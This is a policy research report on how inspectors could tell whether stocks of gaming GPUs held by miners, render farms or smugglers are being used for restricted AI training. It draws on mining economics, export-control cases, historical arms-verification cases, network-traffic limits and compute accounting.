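### Mining companies that moved into AI

CoreWeave, the best-known success, began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum on NVIDIA GPUs. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) describes it as one of the earliest companies to convert mining equipment into computing for rent. The Block reports from CoreWeave's stock market filing that before the Merge, Ethereum mining brought in $9.7 million, or 61% of revenue, which implies total revenue of about $16 million. CoreWeave later grew large on new accelerators rather than its mining cards. By the end of 2024 it had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, according to Fortune (2025). Lockwood, who writes about large computing systems, says it buys GPU clusters from manufacturers such as Dell.

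Kiffer and colleagues report that HIVE and Hut 8 also used mining GPUs for AI and scientific computing. Both companies announced heavy losses after the Merge. A company release reposted by Kalkine Media reports that HIVE's revenue from AI and other high-performance computing roughly tripled to $10.1 million in the year to March 2025, and that its number of GPUs had grown to more than 5,000. That is about $2,000 a GPU for the year, or 23 cents an hour. An H100 would normally earn several times as much, so many of the GPUs were probably older or cheaper models, unless they arrived late in the year or stood idle. HIVE was still mostly a miner in the following year, with revenue of $19.5 million from this business and $278.3 million from mining (HIVE Digital Technologies, 2026).

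PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific will leave Bitcoin mining by 31 December 2026 and that CleanSpark has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease. Bitcoin miners use ASICs, which are useless for AI, so such companies can reuse only their sites and power supply. A former Bitcoin mine therefore doesn't explain a stock of gaming cards. An operator that says its gaming cards mine Bitcoin may still be honest, because services such as NiceHash pay in Bitcoin for mining other coins.

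### What one card earns

The table compares one card's daily mining revenue with the cost of its electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Date | Card and coin | Revenue | Electricity | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before the Merge | RTX 3090, mostly Ethereum | $2.80 | $0.80 | $2.00 |
| Just after the Merge | RTX 3090, Ergo through NiceHash | $0.65 | $0.80 | −$0.15 |
| November 2025 | RTX 5090, Sero | $1.15 | $0.86 | $0.29 |
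| Late May 2026 | RTX 5090, Pearl | $17.19 | $1.20 | $15.99 |
| June 2026 | RTX 5090, Pearl | $6.91 | $1.20 | $5.71 |
| November 2026 | RTX 5090, Pearl | $5.14 | $1.20 | $3.94 |

The figures for 2022 come from Tom's Hardware, which also found that mining Ergo directly could net about $0.70 a day with careful tuning. The November 2025 revenue for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 comes from the calculator site MinerCompare. At 29 cents a day, a $2,000 card would have taken about nineteen years to pay for itself. Anyone who bought thousands of cards, supposedly for mining, between the Merge and early 2026 either made a very bad investment or had another plan for them.

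Pearl began operating on 27 April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reported that an RTX 5090's estimated revenue soon fell from $33.80 to $17.19 a day as more miners joined, most of them using rented cloud cards. The June row uses MiningBoard's *Pearl Mining Hardware*, which gives both revenue and profit. The difference between them is the electricity cost, $1.20. For November, MiningBoard's *PearlHash* gives a profit of $3.94, and adding the same electricity cost brings revenue to $5.14.

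Mining Pearl is a believable use for cards someone already owns, but a weaker reason to have bought new ones. At $3.94 a day, a card that costs about $5,000 would take three and a half years to pay for itself, and revenue has already fallen by 85% from its peak. Other coins still pay little. Kryptex's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080* showed at most 55 cents a day from Conflux, another GPU-mined coin.

MiningBoard also estimates that renting an RTX 5090 to AI users can earn up to $10.70 a day, so an inspector could reasonably ask why a miner doesn't rent out its GPUs instead. The miner may have an innocent reason. A GPU sales specialist quoted by Philpot (2026), in *Pearl (PRL)*, says that the AI rental market has little use for GPUs without the fast networks needed for large-scale training, so Pearl suits them.

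### A coin made from matrix multiplication

Pearl's proof of work comes from *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), by Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein. A miner chooses two matrices and commits to them by publishing a short fingerprint. The software derives random-looking noise from the fingerprint and adds it to the matrices, and the card multiplies the noisy matrices block by block. If a fingerprint of the output falls below the target, the miner wins. Because miners choose the matrices, they could in principle use ones from an AI model and get both a useful product and a chance at a coin.

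Most Pearl miners don't run AI models as they mine. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that Pearl's software checks the matrix multiplication but not where the matrices came from. All 20 proofs that Basu made from random numbers passed the check at reduced difficulty, and a mining pool later accepted 44 submissions from the same kind of program. The most popular mining program appeared to contain no code for running AI models. Basu estimated that in late May 2026 the network had the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, drawing 112 megawatts. About 96% of the 8,012 machines in one pool reported speeds typical of gaming cards, although an A100 accelerator can report a speed similar to an RTX 3090's.

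Pearl mines also look less distinctive than Ethereum mines. Philpot reports that Pearl hardware comes as servers rather than mining machines, though the servers still need little memory, storage or processor power and no expensive network. An inspector who expects open racks and risers could mistake a Pearl mine for an AI data centre, or accept an AI data centre as a Pearl mine.

### Checking the coins

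The public ledger records the amount and time of each coin payment to miners and is very hard to alter afterwards, so an inspector can compare the payments with what the declared cards should have earned. In November 2026, Pearl paid about 2,175 coins per block, with a block every 194 seconds, or about 970,000 coins a day. By MiningBoard's figures, 5,000 RTX 5090s would provide about 1.8% of the network's computing power, so their owner should receive about 17,000 coins a day, worth about $26,000.

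If the owner stopped mining on all 5,000 cards for an eleven-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would lose about 190,000 coins. Anyone who knew which account to watch would easily see the gap. Pools share out rewards steadily, so luck has little effect on what a large miner in a pool receives. Some pools also publish how fast each machine is working, which is how Basu obtained data on 8,012 machines.

The ledger identifies accounts, though, not buildings or cards. An operator can prove that it controls an account by signing a message with the account's secret key, but this doesn't prove that the cards in its warehouse earned the coins. The operator could train a model on its own cards while renting cards elsewhere to mine into the same account. Basu found that mining on rented cards roughly paid for itself in June 2026, so this would have cost very little. Finding enough cards would have been difficult,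 because Vast.ai, a large rental marketplace, had only about 2,000 machines with budget GPUs at the time, and mining had already pushed their use to 94%.

Cards might also be able to earn Pearl coins while training a model. Together AI, a cloud company that works with Pearl's developers, says that the same GPU cycles can be used for training or inference and to produce the coin, and it sells cheaper access to one AI model on this basis. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* reports that Basu disputes that this is useful mining, because he argues that Together AI's GPUs run the model separately from the mining network. Basu estimates that combining inference with mining would reduce mining speed by 10 to 30%. Nobody has published a large training run that also mined Pearl, and training would be harder to adapt because Pearl uses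 small whole numbers. But if this worked, the coins would no longer be evidence that the cards weren't training, and the inspector would have to check where the matrices came from.

### Cards in storage

An owner may instead say that its cards came from an old mine and that it never managed to sell them. This is hard to refute because stored cards produce no mining income, electricity use or customer records for inspectors to check. Prices collapsed in 2022, and an owner might have kept cards for years hoping for a recovery.

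The card's model is a simple check on this story. The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022, after the Merge ended Ethereum mining, so neither it nor any later card can be left over from that mining. Old AMD cards and NVIDIA's GTX 10-series are more believable leftovers, but they matter less because they are poor at training. *What is Pearl?* (2026), by the mining software maker AlphaMine, states that AlphaMine's program could not use either.

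RTX 30-series cards are the difficult case because they were popular with Ethereum miners, can train models, and work with AlphaMine's program. Basu estimated that an RTX 3090 could earn about $4.70 a day from Pearl in June 2026 and would use roughly $0.85 of electricity. An owner who left 5,000 of them in boxes would have given up more than $19,000 a day in profit. That figure may be too high, since Basu's test with rented cards earned only about a fifth as many coins per hour. By November, the profit had shrunk to about 40 cents a card per day, which might not justify setting the cards up again.

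So the owner of stored RTX 3090s should at least be able to explain why it neither sold nor used them during the rush. The explanation would be much less convincing if the owner had recently bought server motherboards and fast network switches.

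## Recorded cases of disputed end uses

Export officials, manufacturers and prosecutors already have to judge what buyers want graphics chips for. Their files contain many false statements about restricted hardware, and some evidence of how they were discovered. Most of the cases involve AI accelerators rather than gaming cards, and all of them concern where chips went, not how much training anyone did with them.

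### Export rules that depend on purpose

A Department of Justice court filing explains that American export rules sort goods by their technical characteristics, but the requirements for each category also depend on the destination, the end user and the end use. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, added another test for advanced chips. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rules for a chip depend partly on whether it is "designed or marketed" for data centres.

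The test is used with total processing performance, the measure the MIRI draft also allows. A gaming chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt from this control. One that scores higher needs a licence for China unless the exporter can use the notified advanced computing exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists this exception among the changes of 2023. The exporter notifies BIS of the planned sale and waits for an answer, and BIS can refuse. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300 and the RTX 5090 about 6,700, so exporters need the exception to sell either card to China without a licence. IAPS concluded that Chinese buyers had partial legal access to such cards as a result.

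"Designed or marketed" refers to the maker's intentions, not the buyer's. Putting 5,000 gaming cards in a data centre does not change how NVIDIA designed or advertised them. IAPS still recommended keeping the distinction for now, because chip designers can engineer their products around a precise technical limit and it knew of no proposed limit that would withstand this. It also wanted BIS to refuse the exception to blacklisted buyers and to any future gaming card that suits large AI workloads. The test is nearly useless to inspectors under a training agreement, because it classifies card models and every operator with a civilian cover would own a model that passes.

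The latest rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does depend on how the chips are used. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or, if the rule covers gaming cards with a total processing performance above 4,800, about 1,790 RTX 5090s. At the Tsinghua group's rate, that many RTX 5090s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

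Two features of the rule would be useful in a training agreement. It adds up sites that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings. It also covers lawfully held chips that are later converted to a forbidden use, even if they have passed to someone who had no part in the original export. But the control depends on the supplier knowing about the forbidden use, so BIS also expects data centres and exporters to investigate their customers.

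The rule exempts some computing based purely on its purpose. Data centres need no licence to supply computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, because BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But recommender systems are also AI models that have to be trained. Two Chinese companies could rent identical chips in the same building to train models, and only one would trigger the licence requirement. BIS will have to find a way to check what each customer is training, and customers now have a reason to describe other AI work as recommendation.

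The consumer exception probably still stands in late 2026, at BIS's discretion as before. BIS's summary of the new rule doesn't mention consumer cards. The rule repeals most of a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced, but the exception is older than that regulation.

One part of the rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless specific evidence overcomes the presumption. The November rule leaves some designers fewer ways to overcome it. A training agreement could likewise presume that any large cluster trains models until its owner shows otherwise. If only 1 in 100 operators were breaking the agreement, this presumption would be wrong about nearly all of them, but it would save inspectors from having to search for job logs and invoices that the owners already have.

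### NVIDIA's driver licence

NVIDIA's licence for its GeForce drivers, the software its gaming cards need to run, forbids using them in data centres. When NVIDIA added this clause at the end of 2017, it made one exception, for blockchain processing. A warehouse of gaming cards could therefore mine Ethereum under the licence, but not render films or train models. A mining company that moved into AI hosting could breach the licence just by installing different software.

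The clause did not define "datacenter". NVIDIA said at the time that it did not mean to stop researchers from using gaming cards for smaller-scale non-commercial work, so universities with GeForce clusters were probably safe but could not be certain.

A breach of the licence is weak evidence of other wrongdoing. Commercial render farms with racks of RTX 5090s arguably breach it, as do Chinese machine rooms that stream games to cafes from consumer cards. If lawful and unlawful operators breach the licence about equally often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a breach barely helps an inspector tell them apart. The blockchain exception could even mislead an inspector, because an operator that claims to mine would look more compliant on paper.

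NVIDIA could use the licence as leverage. IAPS suggested that GPU makers void the warranties of gaming cards they suspect are in data centres in countries of concern, and refuse their owners support and software updates. This would inconvenience evaders, but IAPS thought that a substantial engineering effort could overcome the problems with drivers, support and the cards' awkward shape.

### Buyers who did not have to explain

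In April 2024, Reuters reported, citing Chinese tender documents, that ten organizations had obtained servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Little-known Chinese retailers sold the servers, which were Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte models. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Southwest University and the earthquake administration of Hubei province.

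Reuters could not tell whether the retailers had smuggled the chips or bought them before the rules changed. The tenders are good evidence that the chips reached institutions that American policy meant to deny them, but they show almost nothing about how the chips were used. An earthquake agency that bought them may well be modeling earthquakes, but the purchase alone can't confirm it. Chinese law didn't forbid the purchases, so the buyers advertised openly for the chips and had no reason to invent a purpose.

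Gaming cards attract even fewer questions. IAPS cited news reports of Chinese workshops adapting them for AI servers, and further reports in September 2026 described RTX 5090s being installed in AI servers in bulk. Bulk buying for AI is now so common that one can infer little about a particular buyer from it, and most such purchases are presumably legal where no law restricts AI training.

Micro Center, an American computer retailer, has begun asking RTX 5090 buyers to sign purchaser declarations. This resembles the sampling of buyers that Aarne and Petrie suggest, except that a shop does it at the counter. A dishonest buyer can still sign a declaration, and it doesn't bind the card's next owner. The declarations may still help later, because a false signed statement is easier to prove than an intention, and many declarations from the same few people would suggest that someone was assembling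 a larger holding.

### What smugglers told sellers

In the most firmly established American case, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

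The Wire China uses court documents to describe one of the orders. Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on $55.6 million of hardware, which contained 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. He told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta detained chips that he was trying to export. Hsu presented the order as AI hardware and lied about who would get it, rather than disguising it as equipment for films or games.

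The other cases are allegations. In 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records naming it as the end user to get the manufacturer to approve the orders. A logistics firm then allegedly repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

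The same announcement, which the Maryland intelligence-sharing centre MCAC republished, refers to "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". If the allegation is true, someone set up the machines expecting inspectors to look at them and perhaps count them. An inspector who asked to see a server working would have been harder to mislead.

The Department of Justice's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a cruder front, a Florida company called Janford Realtor that had never taken part in a real estate transaction. Four people allegedly used it to buy GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two of the four alleged exports contained 400 A100s. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports allegations that two US citizens and a Hong Kong national used a company in Thailand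 in a similar way.

### The case that names gaming cards

On 1 October 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) says that he faces three charges over servers with American GPUs, and quotes a prosecutor's allegation of "false paperwork and shipments through third countries". No court has yet tested the charges.

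According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Lui and others allegedly told American manufacturers in paperwork from 2023 to 2024 that the equipment was going to permissible end users in destinations that required no export licence. The equipment went first to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and then to China. Neither account mentions a claim that the servers were for rendering, gaming or mining.

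Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, an article for TweakTown, that the smuggling case names two gaming cards. NVIDIA did not start selling the RTX 5090 until January 2025, after the period in which prosecutors say the scheme operated, so the report does not establish that $300 million worth of gaming cards went to China. The filing may mention the RTX 5090 only as an example of controlled hardware, or the scheme's dates may be less definite than they appear in the summaries.

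The one shipment with a published price also looks like accelerators. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million:

$7.6 million ÷ 27 ≈ $281,000 per server

Eight RTX 4090s cost about $12,800 at their launch price, so a server containing them should have cost a small fraction of the reported price. Eight H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 each cost $200,000 to $240,000, which leaves a plausible amount for the rest of the server. Other shipments may have included RTX 4090s, but the published figures don't show how many.

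The case also suggests how a false destination can be detected. According to prosecutors, the packing list for the 27 servers stated that they contained GPUs that required a licence for export to China. Two months after the order, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that a buyer in China had received them. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Earthmade took in more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. To go unnoticed, a false declaration to a manufacturer has to agree with the many other documents that shippers, banks and officials create about the same goods.

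These declarations were tailored to the rules they were meant to get around. When a sale to China needed a licence and a sale to Malaysia did not, a smuggler had to lie only about the country and the customer. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies with American headquarters or parents. If an agreement restricted training but not other uses, someone evading it would have reason to lie about what the chips were used for instead.

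There is no documented case of a render farm, a cloud gaming service or a cryptocurrency mine serving as cover for forbidden AI training. This is only slightly reassuring, because no agreement yet limits training, so almost nobody has needed such a cover, and a smuggler whose chips have reached China doesn't expect American inspectors to visit. Since civilian cover for gaming cards has been studied only in theory, evidence of how inspectors and analysts handle equipment with two plausible explanations has to come from older weapons cases. In two of the best-known, they made opposite mistakes.

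### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium alloy tubes. Such tubes can be used as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or bombs. They can also be used as casings for small artillery rockets.

The CIA concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. Its analysts argued that Iraq's specifications were stricter and more expensive than rockets required, and that Iraq had tried hard to hide the purchases. Most American intelligence agencies accepted this view in an October 2002 assessment. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were a poor match for a practical centrifuge but had the same alloy and dimensions as the casings of an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already made. The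 State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists.

The United Nations had banned Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so an Iraqi rocket engineer had as much reason to hide the order as a nuclear engineer. This made the secrecy weaker evidence of a nuclear use. The strict specifications also had a non-nuclear explanation, since Iraqi engineers were trying to make an inaccurate rocket more consistent.

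The International Atomic Energy Agency went to the factories, interviewed the engineers and read the design papers. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of any intended use except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons afterwards, also judged in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation.

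In terms of Bayes' rule, the analysts overestimated how strongly the tubes favoured one explanation over the other. They asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but it would have been more useful to ask how often a country with no centrifuge programme would order them. The same mistake is easy to make with graphics cards. A warehouse of RTX 5090s with good cooling and tight security could train a model, but a studio with unreleased films also has a reason to lock the door and say little about what is inside.

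### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s as a civilian organization for biotechnology and medicines. It made vaccines, antibiotics and other products, but it also hid much of the largest biological weapons programme in history. That programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued for years after the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, came into force in 1975.

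The civilian work made good cover because it needed much of the same equipment as weapons work. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and both kinds of laboratory need sealed rooms, filtered air and trained microbiologists. Anyone who checked whether Biopreparat made medicines would have found that it did. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, a factory for agricultural products stood beside a plant designed to mass-produce anthrax if war approached. Much of that capacity was kept idle but ready in peacetime, so even a thorough count of finished weapons would have understated the danger.

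Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for years, but the decisive evidence about Biopreparat came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas, but they still saw things that were hard to reconcile with medicine, including chambers for testing how explosions spread germs through the air. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992.

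Analysts took the tubes as a sign of guilt although they had an innocent use, and Biopreparat's real civilian products were equally weak proof of innocence. Among holders of gaming cards, Biopreparat most resembles the studio that renders real films by day and trains AI models at night. Inspectors at the studio would lack one advantage that the 1991 visitors had, because a forbidden training run doesn't need equipment as distinctive as an explosion chamber. It can use the same cards as the films and a fast network that a lawful AI business would also buy. Inspectors would have to rely more on papers that the engineers wrote for their own use and on people who knew what the work was for, the other kinds of evidence that settled these two cases.

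## What a site visit and business records can show

An inspector at a warehouse of gaming cards can learn a lot without measuring any computation. The machines, cables and disks show what the site could do, and the owner's records and staff give an account of what it did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today and notes that it has strong precedent in other treaties. But inspections take a lot of labour, and they don't show what the cards do after the inspector leaves.

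### Cards, machines and disks

Gaming cards are bulky because their fans blow warm air around inside a desktop case. In a packed server they would overheat each other, so workshops refit them with thin coolers that push the air out the back. Some workshops also add memory. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild cards by hand with more memory than NVIDIA's official models.

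Extra memory lets each card hold more of an AI model, and it makes a count by product name unreliable. An RTX 4090 ships with 24 GB, so 54 of them would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 GB, if gaming memory counts towards it. If a workshop had doubled their memory, 27 would be enough. Inspectors should check the memory on a sample of cards instead of trusting the label.

Neither thinner coolers nor doubled memory proves much by itself. Commercial render farms want dense racks as much as AI companies do, so thin coolers are about as likely in one as in the other. Doubled memory would be odd in a cryptocurrency mine but useful to a film renderer, because film scenes often need more memory than a standard card has. The renderer's logs should then show jobs that needed the extra memory.

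The computers that hold the cards are good evidence of whether an old cryptocurrency mine has been converted to AI training. They are weaker evidence at a render farm or a streaming site, which may already have most of the parts that training needs.

The amount of storage is even less informative. The uncompressed frames of a 90-minute film take up about 8.6 TB, while the 1.4 trillion tokens that trained Puro-2B fit in 3 to 6 TB. The contents are more useful, because a render farm's disks hold scenes, textures and numbered frames, while a training cluster's hold prepared text and a series of saved copies of the model. However, an owner can delete or move such files in an afternoon, so an inspector learns little from finding none.

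### Why training needs fast links

A fast network between machines is harder to explain away, because machines need one to exchange corrections to the model during ordinary training. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each copy of the model would have to send and receive about 1.3 TB of corrections at every training step, or more than 100 GB a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 GPUs running the finished model has to send and receive only the text of questions and answers, about 1.4 MB a second.

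Most lawful uses of gaming cards need little traffic between the machines that hold them, because a card's data mainly goes to or from a storage server, a player or a mining pool. An inspector should therefore check which machines exchange data with each other, as well as how much data they move.

An inspector can read the speed of a link off the network cards and switches. Many render farms manage with one gigabit per second, while Rahman gives 400 gigabits or more as standard in modern AI data centres. An owner who has connected its machines with fast switches should be able to explain why it needs them. For example, a laboratory may simulate hundreds of millions of atoms across many machines, or a studio may split one huge scene among them, as Wald and Parker did. The inspector can ask to see such a job run.

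### A trial of speed limits

Inspectors could also require slow links between machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a MIRI researcher, tested whether capping traffic between machines (an interconnect limit) would block training but still allow inference. They rented two machines with two A100 accelerators each, joined by a 100-gigabit link, and installed a small program that recorded the traffic.

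They trained two language models in the ordinary way and ran finished models that generated text, pictures and short videos. They also tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, a method in which machines train separate copies of the model and combine their results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between machines |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
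| Training with DiLoCo | None for long stretches, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 KB per second |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB per second |

The limit was 1 MB per second, with a second alarm at 2 GB in an hour. Training with DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB but still set off the alarm. A hard cap at that limit would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a finished model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception for that.

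Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge their trial's weaknesses. Their monitor ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily fake its readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds. The trial used just four GPUs, too few to represent a data centre well, and included no rendering, mining, game streaming or scientific simulation.

A cap of 1 MB per second on all traffic would cripple a render farm or a streaming service, because both move about 3 or 4 MB per second for each busy card. Capping only the traffic between machines that hold cards would barely affect either. Inspectors could enforce this narrower limit with their own switches, which would let each machine reach the storage server and the internet but not its neighbours. The storage server could still pass training data between machines, so inspectors would have to monitor it too. Nobody has tested such an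 arrangement, but it would probably disrupt most lawful owners of gaming cards very little.

### Training over slow links

A slow network is weaker evidence that a site isn't training AI models than it was a few years ago. Developers have since trained models over the internet by combining results rarely and compressing what they send, though these models were smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary methods over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

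The machines training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, compressing each number to one byte. Each exchange was about 10 GB, or roughly 4 MB a second averaged over the whole cycle. That traffic would exceed Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit but use only about 3% of a gigabit link. The run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. A later internet run, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP according to Rahman, about half the level at which the draft bans training.

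These methods reduce the quality of the model. Epoch AI reports that using eight groups of machines instead of one reduces quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 groups. By the same rule, using 1,000 gaming cards in 125 separate machines would reduce quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of about 2.6. All the FLOP would still count against the agreement.

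A machine with eight cards can also train a small model without a network. At the Tsinghua group's rate, eight RTX 5090s would reach 10²² FLOP in about ten weeks. So a slow network is good evidence against an ordinary large training run across the whole site, but an inspector who wants to rule out smaller runs needs to know how the cards were used over time.

### Logs, invoices and clients

A render farm's scheduler log should list every job, but the owner can write anything in it. An invoice is better evidence because the client has a copy and the payment passes through a bank. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger checks because an organization can forge documents, though this is harder when its staff can report the forgery.

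An inspector can test the records by tracing a few randomly chosen jobs from the log. For each job, the owner should be able to produce the scene, the frames, the invoice and proof of payment, and the client should remember the order. The inspector can then render one of the frames again on the same model of card, since the MIRI draft allows inspectors to rerun declared work. The image should match the original, and the render time should match the log, because an owner could hide training by logging ten-minute frames as hour-long ones.

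Rerunning a small sample of logged jobs can be enough to detect false entries. Suppose false entries cover 6% of the logged card-hours and a rerun always exposes them. If the inspector picks 50 entries at random, weighted by card-hours, the probability of missing every false one is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%.

Studios will worry about leaks from unreleased films, so the inspector could do the rerun on the studio's premises and take away only the result. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. They read their monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner watches, as Baker and colleagues note.

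### Reconciling a month at a render farm

Records become more useful when an inspector adds up the chip hours they explain. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, in which the operator explains what its chips did and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

Take a declared render farm with 1,000 RTX 5090s. In a 30-day month it has 1,000 × 720 = 720,000 card-hours. Its invoices account for 300,000, which leaves 420,000. The card's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 209.5 trillion FLOP per second. If training kept the cards at 30% of that, a cautious figure for this many cards on an ordinary network, the unexplained hours could supply:

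420,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 209.5 trillion FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 9.5 × 10²² FLOP

That is close to 10²³. The Tsinghua group got about three times as much training out of each card-hour, and at that rate the total would be 3.2 × 10²³. The table shows how long the farm would take to reach the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues if it had the same number of unexplained hours every month.

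| Limit in the draft | FLOP | At 30% of peak speed | At the Tsinghua group's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New training run needs approval | 10²² | 3 days | 1 day |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 32 days | 10 days |
| Ban on new training runs | 10²⁴ | 10 to 11 months | about 3 months |

Faster 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't help the owner stay under a limit, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

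The farm would need nearly complete accounts to show that it had no time for a run that needs approval. At 30% of peak speed, 10²² FLOP takes about 44,000 card-hours, or 6% of the farm's month, so the farm would have to account for 94% of its hours. At the Tsinghua group's rate, it would have to account for 98%. Few honest businesses keep records that good, because artists make test renders that nobody pays for, frames fail, and machines break down.

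A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to rule out, since it would take 4.4 million card-hours, more than the whole farm can supply in six months. But an owner can pause a run and resume it later, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unexplained hours.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, similarly compares the amounts of uranium and plutonium that a facility declares with what its inspectors find. When the result is ambiguous, it can measure the whole stock again because the material is still there, though Baker and colleagues note that this is slow and costly. An inspector can't go back and observe what a GPU did last month, so evidence of its past use has to come from records made at the time.

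### Testing a claim of idleness

The farm's owner will probably say that the cards were idle for the other 420,000 hours. This may well be true, because demand for rendering rises and falls with deadlines. But it is also the easiest claim to make falsely, because the owner needs no output to support it, so it most needs testing. If the owner claimed instead that the cards had rendered unbilled work, the inspector could ask for the frames, and rendering enough of them to fill the gap would take the whole farm about two and a half weeks.

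The job log shows when the cards were idle. Gaps of a few minutes between frames would be nearly useless for training, but it would be ideal if all 1,000 cards stopped for seventeen days in a row, or for fourteen hours every day. Inspectors can check the log against what staff remember. For example, the log would be contradicted if an artist remembered waiting overnight for frames in a week when it shows the farm was empty.

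Inspectors can also check the electricity bill. At the 370 watts that Super Renders Farm measured, 300,000 hours of rendering take about 111,000 kilowatt-hours. If the cards spent their other hours training at their maximum of 575 watts, they would use about 240,000 more, roughly tripling their total consumption. Idle cards would add far less. An owner with a bill that large would have to explain what the cards were doing, and inspectors could check that explanation more easily than a claim that the cards sat idle. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors should also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Meters at the site could show what happened on a particular night, which a monthly total can't.

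Inspectors can also ask whether an explanation makes commercial sense. Baker and colleagues suggest this kind of check, using the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. MiningBoard's top estimate for renting out an RTX 5090 is $10.70 a day. At that rate, the farm gave up as much as $187,000 in the month by not renting out its cards. It may have had a good reason, such as a client who forbids outsiders on machines that hold an unreleased film.

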